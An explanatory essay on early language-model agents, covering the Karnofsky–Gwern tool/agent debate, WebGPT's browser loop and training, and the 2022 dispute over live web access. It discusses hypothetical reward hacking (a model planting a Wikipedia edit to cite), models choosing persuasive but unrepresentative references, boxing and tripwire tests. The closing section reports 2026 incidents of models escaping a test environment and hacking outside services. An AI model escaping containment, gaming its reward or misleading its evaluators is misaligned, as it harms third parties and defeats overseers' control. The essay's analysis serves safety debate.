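# Language models wired to act before ChatGPT: WebGPT, SayCan, ReAct and related systems

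## Predictors, tools and agents: the question before 2021

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, several research groups connected such models to web browsers, robots, software tools and a planner for the board game Diplomacy. The model's output became, for example, a search query or a robot's next movement. This work bore on a ten-year-old argument over whether an AI that only supplies information is a safe tool, or whether people can easily turn it into something that acts, and will do so.

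### How a text predictor comes to do anything useful

Suppose someone types "Find me a train to Leeds that arrives before noon on Friday." A language model receives this as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, so as to raise the probability of whichever token really did come next. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

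P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Software can use a language model's token probabilities in two ways. It can generate text by repeatedly picking a likely token, appending it and running the model again. It can also use the model to calculate the probability of a finished sentence, for example to rank "check the timetable" above "water the plants" as a continuation of a traveller's request for a train. Neither method looks up a train, so a model with nothing attached to it is only a predictor. A model trained only to predict text may well continue the request with a second traveller's question, because that is often what comes next on a web forum.

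Prompting steers the predictor through its input. Someone writes out a few travel requests, each followed by the correct timetable query, and puts the Leeds request last. The most likely continuation is then another query in the same format. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the input.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the weights. Developers might collect a few thousand requests, each paired with the query an experienced booking clerk typed for it, and continue training the model on those pairs. Fine-tuning on recordings of what people did is called behaviour cloning. *GPT-3 demos*, a summer 2020 issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed, illustrates the difference in labour between fine-tuning and prompting. Its author had been generating fake podcast episodes by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-2 on a show's back catalogue, which took 600 to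 1,000 passes over the data and about half an hour on a GPU. With the much larger GPT-3, the author pasted in some thirty old episodes, typed "Title:" and got new ones.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions without being given the correct query and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 if the ticket it selects reaches Leeds before noon and 0 if not. Training then makes the choices that led to high reward more probable. The system can discover queries that no clerk ever typed, but also ways to earn reward that nobody intended. For tasks without a simple check, developers train a second network, called a reward model, on people's comparisons between outputs and use its scores as the reward.

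### Google Maps and the "master program"

The distinction between tools and agents that later writers argued over comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent.

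Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his critique, defines tools and agents in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky saw no reason they could not do the same in a general AI, which in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

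Some of the institute's supporters had objected to Karnofsky that gathering data is itself an action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed, or collect more through a predetermined set of simple, safe actions, such as calls to Google's API. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. OpenAI's WebGPT, nine years later, came fairly close to this description. Others had told him that competition would push developers to build agents anyway. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory, so the sensible remedy was security against the launch of such agents.

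He had tried out the idea a year earlier in a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky wrote his tool as a short program that runs through every possible action, calls a function named `prediction_function` to forecast the outcome, scores that outcome against the user's wishes, and ends with the line `report($leading_action)`. Tallinn thought the prediction function hid all the hard problems. He also described a trivial "master" program that would repeatedly query the predictor for the best packets to send to the internet in pursuit of some goal, and asked whether it wasn't rather trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding such a main loop.

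Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely", because a program sending packets might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with money. The two men therefore largely agreed that the conversion could be done, but differed over whether people would do it. Karnofsky had written that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and he eventually attributed much of their disagreement to "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use such a system. That seems right, and it is why settling the argument required evidence about what developers do when they have a good predictor.

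### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thought that tool AI was unstable for two reasons. (He has gone on revising the essay, so some of its examples are later than 2016.)

One is economic. A person who must approve each action slows the whole process, and that delay matters more as the machine improves. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, which implies that if a fraction h of the total time belongs to the human, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading system whose overseer accounts for half of the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human picked among the program's suggestions. By his account,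 from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Chess and trading suit this argument, though, because both give a quick and unambiguous score, and a lost game of chess harms nobody. Where an error does serious harm or is slow to come to light, human review may be worth the delay. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters can hold agents back, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". He also doubts that human review stays useful for long, since people who rely on a system lose the skill to correct it, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

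His other reason, which is less familiar but which he considers more important, is that acting also makes a system better at inference and learning. Suppose a program must locate the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get within an error of ε. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means roughly ten questions instead of about a thousand. Real problems are messier, but Gwern collects many similar cases, from clinical trials that stop early to networks that search for their own training images.

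Data recorded from experts also lacks examples of the stupidest mistakes, because experts avoid them. Go programs that learned only from human games could respond badly to "ladders", a capturing sequence that good players do not pursue when it is bound to fail. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself. Gwern writes that this self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

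If the essay's case rested only on its list of actions, I think it would weaken Karnofsky's argument less than it first appears to, since many of those actions happen inside the machine.

The list includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, as well as the choice of training examples and the tuning of a network's design. A system with all of these could still print its answer and stop, which makes it a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Even AlphaGo, after millions of games against itself, can simply display its move. The argument is strong against systems that learn only from a fixed data set, but much weaker against leaving the last step to a person. It is strongest where the useful action reaches outside the machine, as a web search does.

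Gwern's list of the dangers of tools included one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a program good enough at searching for plans to be useful might find a dangerous intermediate step, such as acquiring more computers, and carry it out. Gwern later wrote that this had struck him as "mostly theoretical" until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after training only to predict text. The observation is a good one, but it points to a different mechanism from Bostrom's. Much human writing describes people pursuing aims, so a model that predicts such writing well can also continue a plan. Gwern counts this kind of imitation as a form of RL, which stretches the term, since nobody had rewarded GPT-3 for how any plan turned out.

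*Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, argued that if a tool must find the most effective plan for a goal, and the tool is itself its owner's most effective resource, then the best plan may be to convert it into an agent. That would require a system that compares plans by their results. The conversions of 2020 to 2022 did not require such a system because people carried them out.

### The action loop

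Tallinn's main loop, with a language model in the predictor's place, looks like this:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat until finished or out of steps:
    action = language_model(history)
    observation = execute(action)
    history = history + action + observation
```

Only the third line is the language model. The rest is the wrapper, ordinary code that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. For the Leeds request, the model might first produce `search: trains to Leeds, Friday morning`. The wrapper runs the search and adds the timetable to the history. On the next pass the model receives the request, its earlier query and the timetable, and the most likely continuation is now a choice of train. The model remembers nothing between passes, so the wrapper sends it the history each time, and a mistake in that history affects every later prediction.

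A system that runs this loop is an agent in the sense used here, because it chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again in pursuit of a given goal. Calling it an agent does not imply that it has wishes of its own. If `execute(action)` becomes `display(action)` and the loop ends there, the same model is again a tool in Karnofsky's sense. His design had a list of possible actions and an explicit score for each, and a language model has neither. But a language model writes its suggestions as text, and computers already accept many instructions as text.

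### GPT-3 at the command line

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June, the company began to let invited outsiders use it through an API, which took in text over the internet and returned the model's continuation. At first these users could not fine-tune the model, so they could get new behaviour from it only by changing the prompt or writing code around it.

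The command line was an obvious place to try language models, since a shell such as Bash takes text commands and prints text results. OpenAI's API page included a "natural language shell" among its examples, and Dynamically Typed listed translating plain English into Bash commands among the things GPT-3 could do.

*OpenAI natural language shell example*, a short program that dpoulopoulos posted on GitHub, shows how little this took. The prompt holds six worked examples, including "List files" with `ls -l` and "Push to master" with `git push origin master`. A loop reads a request from the user, adds it to the prompt, calls the `davinci` version of GPT-3 and appends the resulting command to the prompt for next time. The program then asks the user whether to run the command. The default answer is yes, so the user only has to press Enter to approve it.

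The shell program is still a tool by the definition above, because a person makes each request and approves each command, and no visible line of the code returns the command's output to the model. The posted copy does not show when the code was written. Gwern recalled years later that within weeks, in June 2020, somebody had connected the API to a command line and tried to make it run autonomously. That may well have happened, but the recollection is weak evidence, and the shell program does not confirm it.

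A better-documented attempt came a year later and used a browser. On 17 June 2021 the developer Sharif Shameem reported that he had given GPT-3 access to Chrome with the objective "please buy me Airpods". A web page's code was too long for one prompt, so Shameem (2021) split it into pieces and gave each piece to a separate prompt, which proposed an action such as a click. Another prompt then picked the best proposal. GPT-3 reached the product page on Walmart's site but got sidetracked by the privacy policy.

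## WebGPT: teaching GPT-3 to use a browser (2021)

Shameem had steered GPT-3 through a shop's website with prompts alone. In the same year, researchers at Facebook, Google and OpenAI trained language models to search so that their answers would be correct and up to date. A language model has no information later than its training data, and when it lacks the information it needs, it often makes up something plausible, which researchers call a hallucination.

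*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), from Facebook AI Research, used two models. One took the conversation so far and wrote a search query. The other took the conversation and the pages Bing found for that query, and wrote the reply. To train them, the researchers paired crowdworkers for 9,633 conversations in which only one person had a search engine. They recorded that person's queries, the sentences they selected from the results, and the replies.

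Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished system and rated about 750 of its replies. They judged it knowledgeable 46.5% of the time, against 38.6% for a version without search, and factually wrong 5.3% of the time, against 7.1%. It still made some errors when the search had found the right page. For example, it credited Bruno Mars with work on "Bodak Yellow" because it mixed up evidence about him and Cardi B. In July 2021 the lab released a public chatbot that used this kind of search. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) reported that hallucinations fell from 9.1% with the chatbot's predecessor to 3.0%. But the query writer ran before the results came in and played no further part in the reply, so the system did not revise the query and try again if a search went badly.

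*Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, September 2021) describes agents that sent a query to a keyword search engine over Wikipedia, received snippets from the best passages found so far, and adjusted the query, for up to 20 steps. Adjusting the query helps when its original wording is wrong. For example, a search for the winner of season 2 of the "great british baking show" brings up *The Great American Baking Show*, because the British programme is called *Bake Off*. Requiring the page's title to contain "bake", and then also "2", leads to the right series and its winner.

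The researchers had no recordings of expert searchers to copy, so they wrote a program that was given the correct answer, tried many refinements of each query and kept whichever improved the results most. T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, learned from these artificial sessions by behaviour cloning. A network with about a hundredth as many parameters learned by RL. The best cloned model ranked a passage containing the answer first for 52.6% of the test questions, compared with 48.0% for the RL agent and 44.9% for a single keyword search with re-ranked results. The difference in size made the comparison between the cloned model and the RL agent unequal. The RL agent relied on one strategy, which was to add a search term and double its weight.

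OpenAI solved the shortage of recordings by paying people to make them. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that searched, opened pages, scrolled, copied out passages and then wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. The references were mainly meant to help the people who judged the answers. To judge an unsourced paragraph on why soap removes grease, they would have to research the chemistry or guess, but if the source extracts are included, they only have to check whether those support the paragraph. This matters for training because developers can reward accuracy only where someone can recognise it.

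### One question through the loop

The browser was text-only. OpenAI's wrapper fetched a web page, reduced it to plain text, numbered its links and wrote a summary of the current state of the search. GPT-3 had to respond to this summary with one command from a short list.

| Command | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|
| `Search <query>` | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link <number>` | Opens the link |
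| `Find in page: <text>` | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote: <text>` | Saves the text as a reference, if the page contains it |
| `Scrolled down` / `Scrolled up` | Moves one, two or three steps |
| `Top` / `Back` | Goes to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and asks for the answer |
| `End: Nonsense` / `End: Controversial` | Stops without an answer |

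The wrapper ignored any other output but still deducted it from the allowance of actions, which was 100 in the main tests.

Nakano and colleagues print one summary from partway through a search on the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model has already searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", clicked on a blog post called "Gifts From Crows", quoted a sentence from it and returned to the search results. The summary contains the question, the quoted claim that only crows and their relatives are known to give gifts to humans, a list of the four past actions and the visible part of the results page, which has two links numbered 0 and 1. It also gives the number of actions left, 96, and ends with a label for the next action. If the model continues with `Clicked on link 0`, the wrapper opens a page about making friends with crows, writes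 a new summary and calls the model again.

The simple loop in the previous section added every action and observation to a growing history. WebGPT's wrapper instead started each step with a fresh context, so the model had access to nothing from earlier steps except what the summary recorded. Once the model leaves the blog post about crows, the sentence it quoted is the only part of the post it still has. Quoting therefore collected references for the reader and was also the only way to carry a page's contents forward. The wrapper accepted a quotation only if the words appeared on the page, so WebGPT could not invent one.

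Browsing ended when the model issued an `End` command, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its references. If the model had collected at least one reference and had not declined to answer, the wrapper gave it the question and the numbered extracts, but not the pages they came from. The model then wrote its answer, citing the extracts by number. Nothing at this stage forced the answer to agree with the extracts.

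One randomly chosen sample in the paper answers a question about why people consider some words "bad". The model collected five extracts from three websites, but all the citations in its answer are to one page from Vermont Public Radio, and the text is mostly a close paraphrase of that page. The answer is clear and well supported, but it draws on fewer sources than five references might suggest.

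The wrapper also removed results from Reddit and Quora, so that the model could not copy existing answers, and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

WebGPT was an agent in the sense used here while it browsed, but the user received only text and decided what to do with it. WebGPT's short list of commands also resembles the safe, fixed actions that Karnofsky would have allowed his tool. None of the commands fills in a form or buys anything, but following links on the live web can still have side effects, and people later argued over whether OpenAI should have allowed it.

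### Demonstrations and comparisons

Nakano and colleagues wrote that a language model with only its original training could not have operated this browser, because that training had not covered the format of valid commands. They credited the original training with much of what the task requires, including reading comprehension and the ability to compose an answer, and called the use of such models "crucial". GPT-3 lacked the conventions of this particular browser. A prompt can also convey conventions, as Shameem's had, so the remark does not establish that fine-tuning was necessary.

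Contractors demonstrated the task by answering questions in a graphical version of the browser, which gave them essentially the same information and actions as the model. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes. About 92% of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". In behaviour cloning, each step of a demonstration became a training example, with the summary of the browser's state as the input and the contractor's command as the correct continuation. OpenAI trained three sizes of GPT-3 this way, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

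Behavior cloning trains a model to copy what people did, whether or not their answers were good, and is unlikely to make the model much better than those people. The researchers therefore also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question, usually both from models, and judged which was better. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Together, the demonstrations and comparisons took more than 5,000 hours of paid work.

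When comparing answers, contractors could rate how trustworthy each source was, mark every claim as strongly supported, weakly supported or unsupported, and rate the answers for coherence before giving an overall verdict. A claim counted as "supported" if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to find out whether it was true, because the researchers had decided that independent research would be too difficult and too subjective. The researchers then trained the reward model on the overall verdict alone, because predicting the other ratings as well had not made it noticeably more accurate.

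Two contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, so the human preference data was noisy. It also came from a small, well-instructed group. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with university degrees, and five of them provided about half of the data.

From these verdicts the researchers trained a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer with its references and puts out a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one to the other:

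P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The researchers trained the reward model to match these probabilities to the recorded judgments, counting a tie as half a win for each side. They used about 16,000 comparisons for training and the other 5,500 for evaluation.

### Sixty-four attempts instead of reinforcement learning

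OpenAI tried two ways of getting better answers out of the reward model. One was RL. Starting from the cloned model, the system browsed, wrote an answer and received the reward model's score at the end of the session, minus a penalty for drifting away from the cloned model:

total reward = r(question, answer) − β × Σ log [ P_RL(token) / P_clone(token) ]

The sum runs over every token the model produces. P_RL and P_clone are the probabilities that the model in training and the cloned model assign to that token, and β was 0.02. The penalty grows when the model in training favours text the cloned model would rarely produce. It is needed because a reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement. Without some restraint, RL tends to find answers that score very well but that people do not like, a problem known as overoptimisation.

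The other method, best-of-n selection (also called rejection sampling), needs no further training. The cloned model makes, say, 64 separate attempts at the same question, each with its own searches, and the reward model picks the answer with the highest score. This takes a lot of compute, because each attempt can involve up to 100 browser actions, or up to 6,400 for a single final answer.

Choosing the best of 64 attempts worked better than RL. With the largest model, people preferred the chosen attempt to an ordinary attempt by the cloned model 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model to the cloned one 58% of the time. Combining RL with selection gave little improvement over selection alone, so the system that OpenAI presented as its best was the cloned 175-billion-weight model with best-of-64 selection and no RL. Everything this model could do in a browser came from its original training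 and from copying people. The system used the reward model only to select which attempt a user would see.

The paper suggests several reasons. The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts cover many more sites than one, so the reward model can score each one afterward based on what it found. The reward model was trained mostly on comparisons of answers from cloned models and from selection, so it may have been less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that RL produced. RL also makes a model's output less varied, which leaves selection with less to choose from. The researchers had also tuned the cloned model carefully, which alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and RL. The result is therefore poor evidence against RL for browsing in general. It comes from one reward model, with a penalty and a stopping point that the researchers chose partly by trial.

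Collecting more demonstrations would have improved the answers only slowly. Doubling their number raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, enough by the formula above to win about 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as many. Doubling the number of weights raised the score by roughly 0.09 points.

### How good the answers were

The researchers tested the best model on ELI5 questions held out of training. In one test, contractors following the detailed instructions described above compared the model's answers with those that demonstrators had written using the same browser. They preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone should not be expected to get past 50%. That is reasonable, but the comparison was not quite even, because the demonstrator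 made one attempt and the model's answer was selected from 64.

The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the ones Reddit users had voted highest, and people preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. The best earlier system that the paper mentions was preferred 23% of the time over the same kind of answer, but it used far less computation. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions and used a search engine to check claims that were not obvious to them.

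The researchers put more trust in the comparison with demonstrators than in the more striking 69% from the comparison with Reddit answers. Even without references, WebGPT's answers differ in style from Reddit posts, so the judges could probably often tell them apart. Many questions on the forum receive only a few careless answers, and people who post there want original, simplified explanations, which the judges were not looking for.

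Both tests used the kind of question the model had trained on. The researchers also tested it on less familiar questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 that Hilton had helped to write. These invite false answers by touching on common misconceptions, for example about what happens if you smash a mirror. People answered 94% of them truthfully. GPT-3's best score had been 58%, with a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful and careful.

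WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The reply "I have no comment" counts as true. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 with the helpful prompt gave that reply to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer. WebGPT's lead is therefore larger than the gap between GPT-3's 58% and its own 75% implies. The researchers had cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens because the test calls for short ones, and this accidentally left about 3% of them empty. Those counted as true but uninformative, and were too few to change this conclusion. A quarter of WebGPT's answers were false, whereas on ELI5 its answers had been about as accurate as the demonstrators'.

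Browsing also helped with simple facts. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, GPT-3 gave the exact answer 58.7% of the time after a little fine-tuning, and 69.5% when it also received the output of the cloned WebGPT model. A specialised question-answering system scored slightly lower, at 68.9%, though WebGPT used much more computation and could search the live web.

### What references could not fix

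Some of the false answers repeated claims from unreliable websites. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The researchers suspected that ELI5 questions had given the model little practice with topics on which much of the web is wrong, and they proposed training it on questions chosen because they were likely to cause mistakes. WebGPT answered the mirror question well, saying that you might cut yourself and annoy people.

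The model also seemed to accept the assumptions in a question, though the evidence for this is suggestive at most. The researchers took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. The believing question about the moon landing was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" At all three model sizes, believing questions drew inaccurate answers more often than the others did. However, the sample was only 60 questions, and the phrasing had no clear effect on how often the models endorsed or contradicted the false beliefs. They contradicted the beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and this tendency grew with model size.

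WebGPT's answers also introduced their own assumptions. Of 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture.

The training method had a deeper problem, because contractors judged each answer by extracts that the model had selected. An answer that quotes three good sources on one side of a question and omits ten on the other can look well supported, and contractors were not required to look for the missing ones. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged models to pick references that contractors would find convincing, even if these did not fairly reflect the evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that there were "already signs of this happening", and that references would eventually not be enough to evaluate accuracy, because more capable models would be better at choosing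 persuasive ones. It hoped to address this through debate, in which models search for evidence both for and against a claim.

References can mislead readers as well as trainers by making an answer seem more authoritative than it is. WebGPT's errors on ordinary questions were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its extracts, and the contractors found these hard to spot.

Citations remain a weak point in 2026. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) studied research reports by 14 language models and found that the links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest aspect of the citations for every provider. It got worse when the models searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports benchmark figures in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's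 Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims in chat agents' answers rested on search results the agents had not cited, and that others had no support in any page they had retrieved.

Hilton, who helped lead the project, saw such weaknesses as part of the reason for building WebGPT, as he explained in a January 2022 post, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. By truthful models he meant ones that rarely state a falsehood they could have been expected to avoid. He saw trying to build them as practice for alignment, the problem of getting much more capable AI systems to do what people want. He thought training on human judgements would probably go a long way towards truthfulness, but "there are signs of this objective breaking down with WebGPT", and it was better to deal with the problem while the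 stakes were low.

He also wrote that he would have expected a project aimed purely at capability to put much less effort into human feedback. This is plausible for the comparisons but less so for the demonstrations, which taught the model to browse, so anyone who wanted a browsing model would have had reason to collect them.

Hilton told the science writer Chris Patrick in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, "I think most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice." According to the interview, Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a version that people could chat with. When he left OpenAI, he handed it to his co-author John Schulman, and it eventually became ChatGPT.

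## The dispute over giving a language model live internet access

OpenAI gave WebGPT live access to the web during both training and use. Nakano and colleagues discussed the risks in a short section near the end of their paper. They wrote that live access let the model give up-to-date answers but might also harm the user or other people. For example, a model that could fill in web forms could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then quote the article as a source. No contractor would have demonstrated this, but if the model happened to do it during RL, the training would probably reinforce it.

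The danger arises because the reward model received the question, the answer and the extracts, but no record of how the language model had obtained them. An extract that the language model had planted could therefore score as well as a genuine one. The penalty for drifting away from the cloned model would have discouraged such an unusual series of commands but not ruled it out.

WebGPT could affect the outside world only by sending searches to Bing and following existing links. It couldn't fill in forms, and the researchers judged the risk that it would exploit side effects to be "very low". They added that a capable enough system might use those two actions to gain wider access, but that WebGPT was nowhere near that level. They argued that as models improved, developers should have to meet a rising burden of proof that web access was safe, "even at train time". They also suggested tripwire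 tests to detect early on whether a model is exploiting its environment. They did not say how capable a model would have to be before the burden became heavy, or what would count as proof.

Following a link can also have side effects, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of WebGPT. In an online discussion in December 2021, one commenter took OpenAI to mean that WebGPT could send websites only requests that fetch a page, not requests that submit a form. Under web standards, fetching a page should change nothing, but the commenter pointed out that many websites ignore this. Browsers had become more cautious about loading links in advance, the commenter added, because doing so had logged people out, deleted files and even banned users. The effectiveness of WebGPT's limits therefore depended partly on whether websites followed the standards.

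### Habryka, Hilton and Christiano

The fullest argument over WebGPT took place online in August 2022. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum LessWrong, called the project approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought this was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risk. He was worried about the training, though he did not think that GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. He argued that training on the live web rewards a model for agency, the pursuit of a goal through many steps of its own choosing. The model's actions there can also have permanent effects, which makes it hard to supervise. Habryka guessed that WebGPT's main effect would be to draw more people into this kind of work, and he mentioned Adept, a start-up training models to operate software.

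Hilton had addressed a similar objection that January in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, and the discussion turned to that passage. He reasoned that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. Light restrictions would therefore achieve little, and restrictions heavy enough to matter would greatly hinder research. He preferred to assess the risks conservatively in advance, monitor the models and let problems come to light while the stakes were low. This would also give labs practice at judging such risks. He did think researchers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that *require* side effects in the real world, whereas WebGPT's task required only reading and writing an answer.

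Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argued that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, labs should restrict access heavily, even if that is inconvenient. "Boxing is costly," he wrote, using the usual term for keeping an AI isolated from the outside world. He also argued that even partial restrictions help, because they make it harder for a model to build a good picture of the world or learn to manipulate people. He found Hilton's point about early discovery reasonable, but thought such work needed strong safeguards and a clear warning that this line of research should end quite soon. He thought the WebGPT work had not conveyed that warning. The paper's sentence about the burden of proof partly conveys it, but sets no point at which the research should stop.

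Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed defence. He had a stake in the project. The paper thanks him and Beth Barnes for suggesting it, and he had told the team early on that he thought the case for going ahead was clear. He believed that catastrophic risk comes mainly from models that optimise in ways people don't understand, or that behave well in training only because it serves some other aim. In his view, making models more intelligent brings both dangers closer, and giving them web access adds little risk by comparison.

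For an assistant that answers difficult medical questions, Christiano would choose a fairly weak model that can look things up online over a more intelligent one without internet access. He argued that withholding the web adds "a tiny bit of safety" but sacrifices a lot of capability that a lab could have gained without making the model smarter.

He also thought that isolating a model from the internet gives a false sense of security. A model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access could very likely cause harm without it, so a single leak could lead to catastrophe at a lab that relied on isolation. He thought developers should instead build an AI that would not harm them even when it had the chance, and should not build it if they could not ensure that. If a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat its reward, he expected people to learn a lot from the example, with almost no direct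 harm.

Christiano's trade-off is convincing for a lab that will stop at a fixed level of usefulness, but a lab that wants as much capability as possible will use both the smarter model and web access. Christiano considered something like this. He thought leaving powerful models unused was neither stable nor desirable, and expected that almost all of the acceleration in AI came from products that attract investment or from building bigger models. Habryka thought WebGPT itself was likely to increase the economic returns from AI, and counted it among the research bringing dangerous AI closer fastest.

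Christiano said that his view would be very different if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka suggested 1% as a more reasonable starting point, since by his estimate the project took up 4 to 5% of the company's research staff and seemed close to commercial use. Staff time is a poor measure of danger, but neither man had a better one. Christiano conceded that WebGPT might do harm by making the whole area look exciting. He could imagine that harm making it a mistake on balance to publish WebGPT, but he did not think it was one.

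Habryka also supported his criticism by quoting OpenAI's own recent post on its alignment plans, which said that models helping with alignment research would not need "unrestricted access to the internet". He took this as a plan to rely on boxing. Another participant thought the more natural plan was to isolate a model during training, so that it came out aligned, and connect it to the internet afterwards. Habryka answered that he objected to WebGPT largely because OpenAI had trained it with direct internet access, and he expected bad things to happen during training.

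### Was it reinforcement learning on the internet?

OpenAI ran reinforcement learning with the browser connected to the live web. It drew 90% of the questions from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA, and allowed between 20 and 100 browsing actions per session. After each session, Nakano and colleagues added 15 rounds in which the model only wrote answers, using the references it had just collected, so only one round in 16 involved browsing.

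The best version of WebGPT, however, used no reinforcement learning, so it had never learned from the results of its own browsing. If it had stumbled on a harmful trick in one of its 64 attempts, it would have been no more likely to use that trick again.

The best model made 64 attempts at each question on the live web, though users saw just one answer, and this multiplied any accidental effects of its browsing. Habryka's concern about permanent effects therefore applies to this model too, while his concern about rewarding agency applies only to the RL experiments. The phrase "reinforcement learning on the internet" fits those experiments but is misleading for the system OpenAI presented. This weakens his argument only slightly, since it was mostly about where such research would lead.

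### Did others follow?

The research continued in the direction Habryka expected, at least at OpenAI. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would "no longer" let its most advanced models use the internet during training, which implies that they had used it until then. Several companies also now offer models that search the web and write long reports with citations.

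It is much harder to establish whether WebGPT caused any of this. A participant in the 2022 exchange pointed out that Facebook had published its search-assisted chatbot months earlier, which would make OpenAI a follower. Someone else replied that Facebook's model had far less freedom, since it could not start new searches or click on links. Nakano and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that used behaviour cloning and RL to control web browsers for other tasks. The idea predated WebGPT, and anyone with a good language model had commercial reasons to try it.

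Habryka's best evidence was that he knew of no other project, except perhaps Adept, that trained a model so directly on internet access. That makes it plausible that WebGPT had some influence, but showing it would require knowing why other labs began similar work. WebGPT's link to ChatGPT adds little evidence, since ChatGPT launched without a browser.

### OpenAI takes training offline

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out a policy of training its frontier models, the most advanced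 ones, without live internet access.

In October, OpenAI had explained its rule limiting live internet access. As IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported, the company acknowledged that live access is useful for teaching models to browse. But live access also gives a capable model with the wrong aims a chance to affect systems outside OpenAI's control. The company will keep the rule until its safeguards justify wider access.

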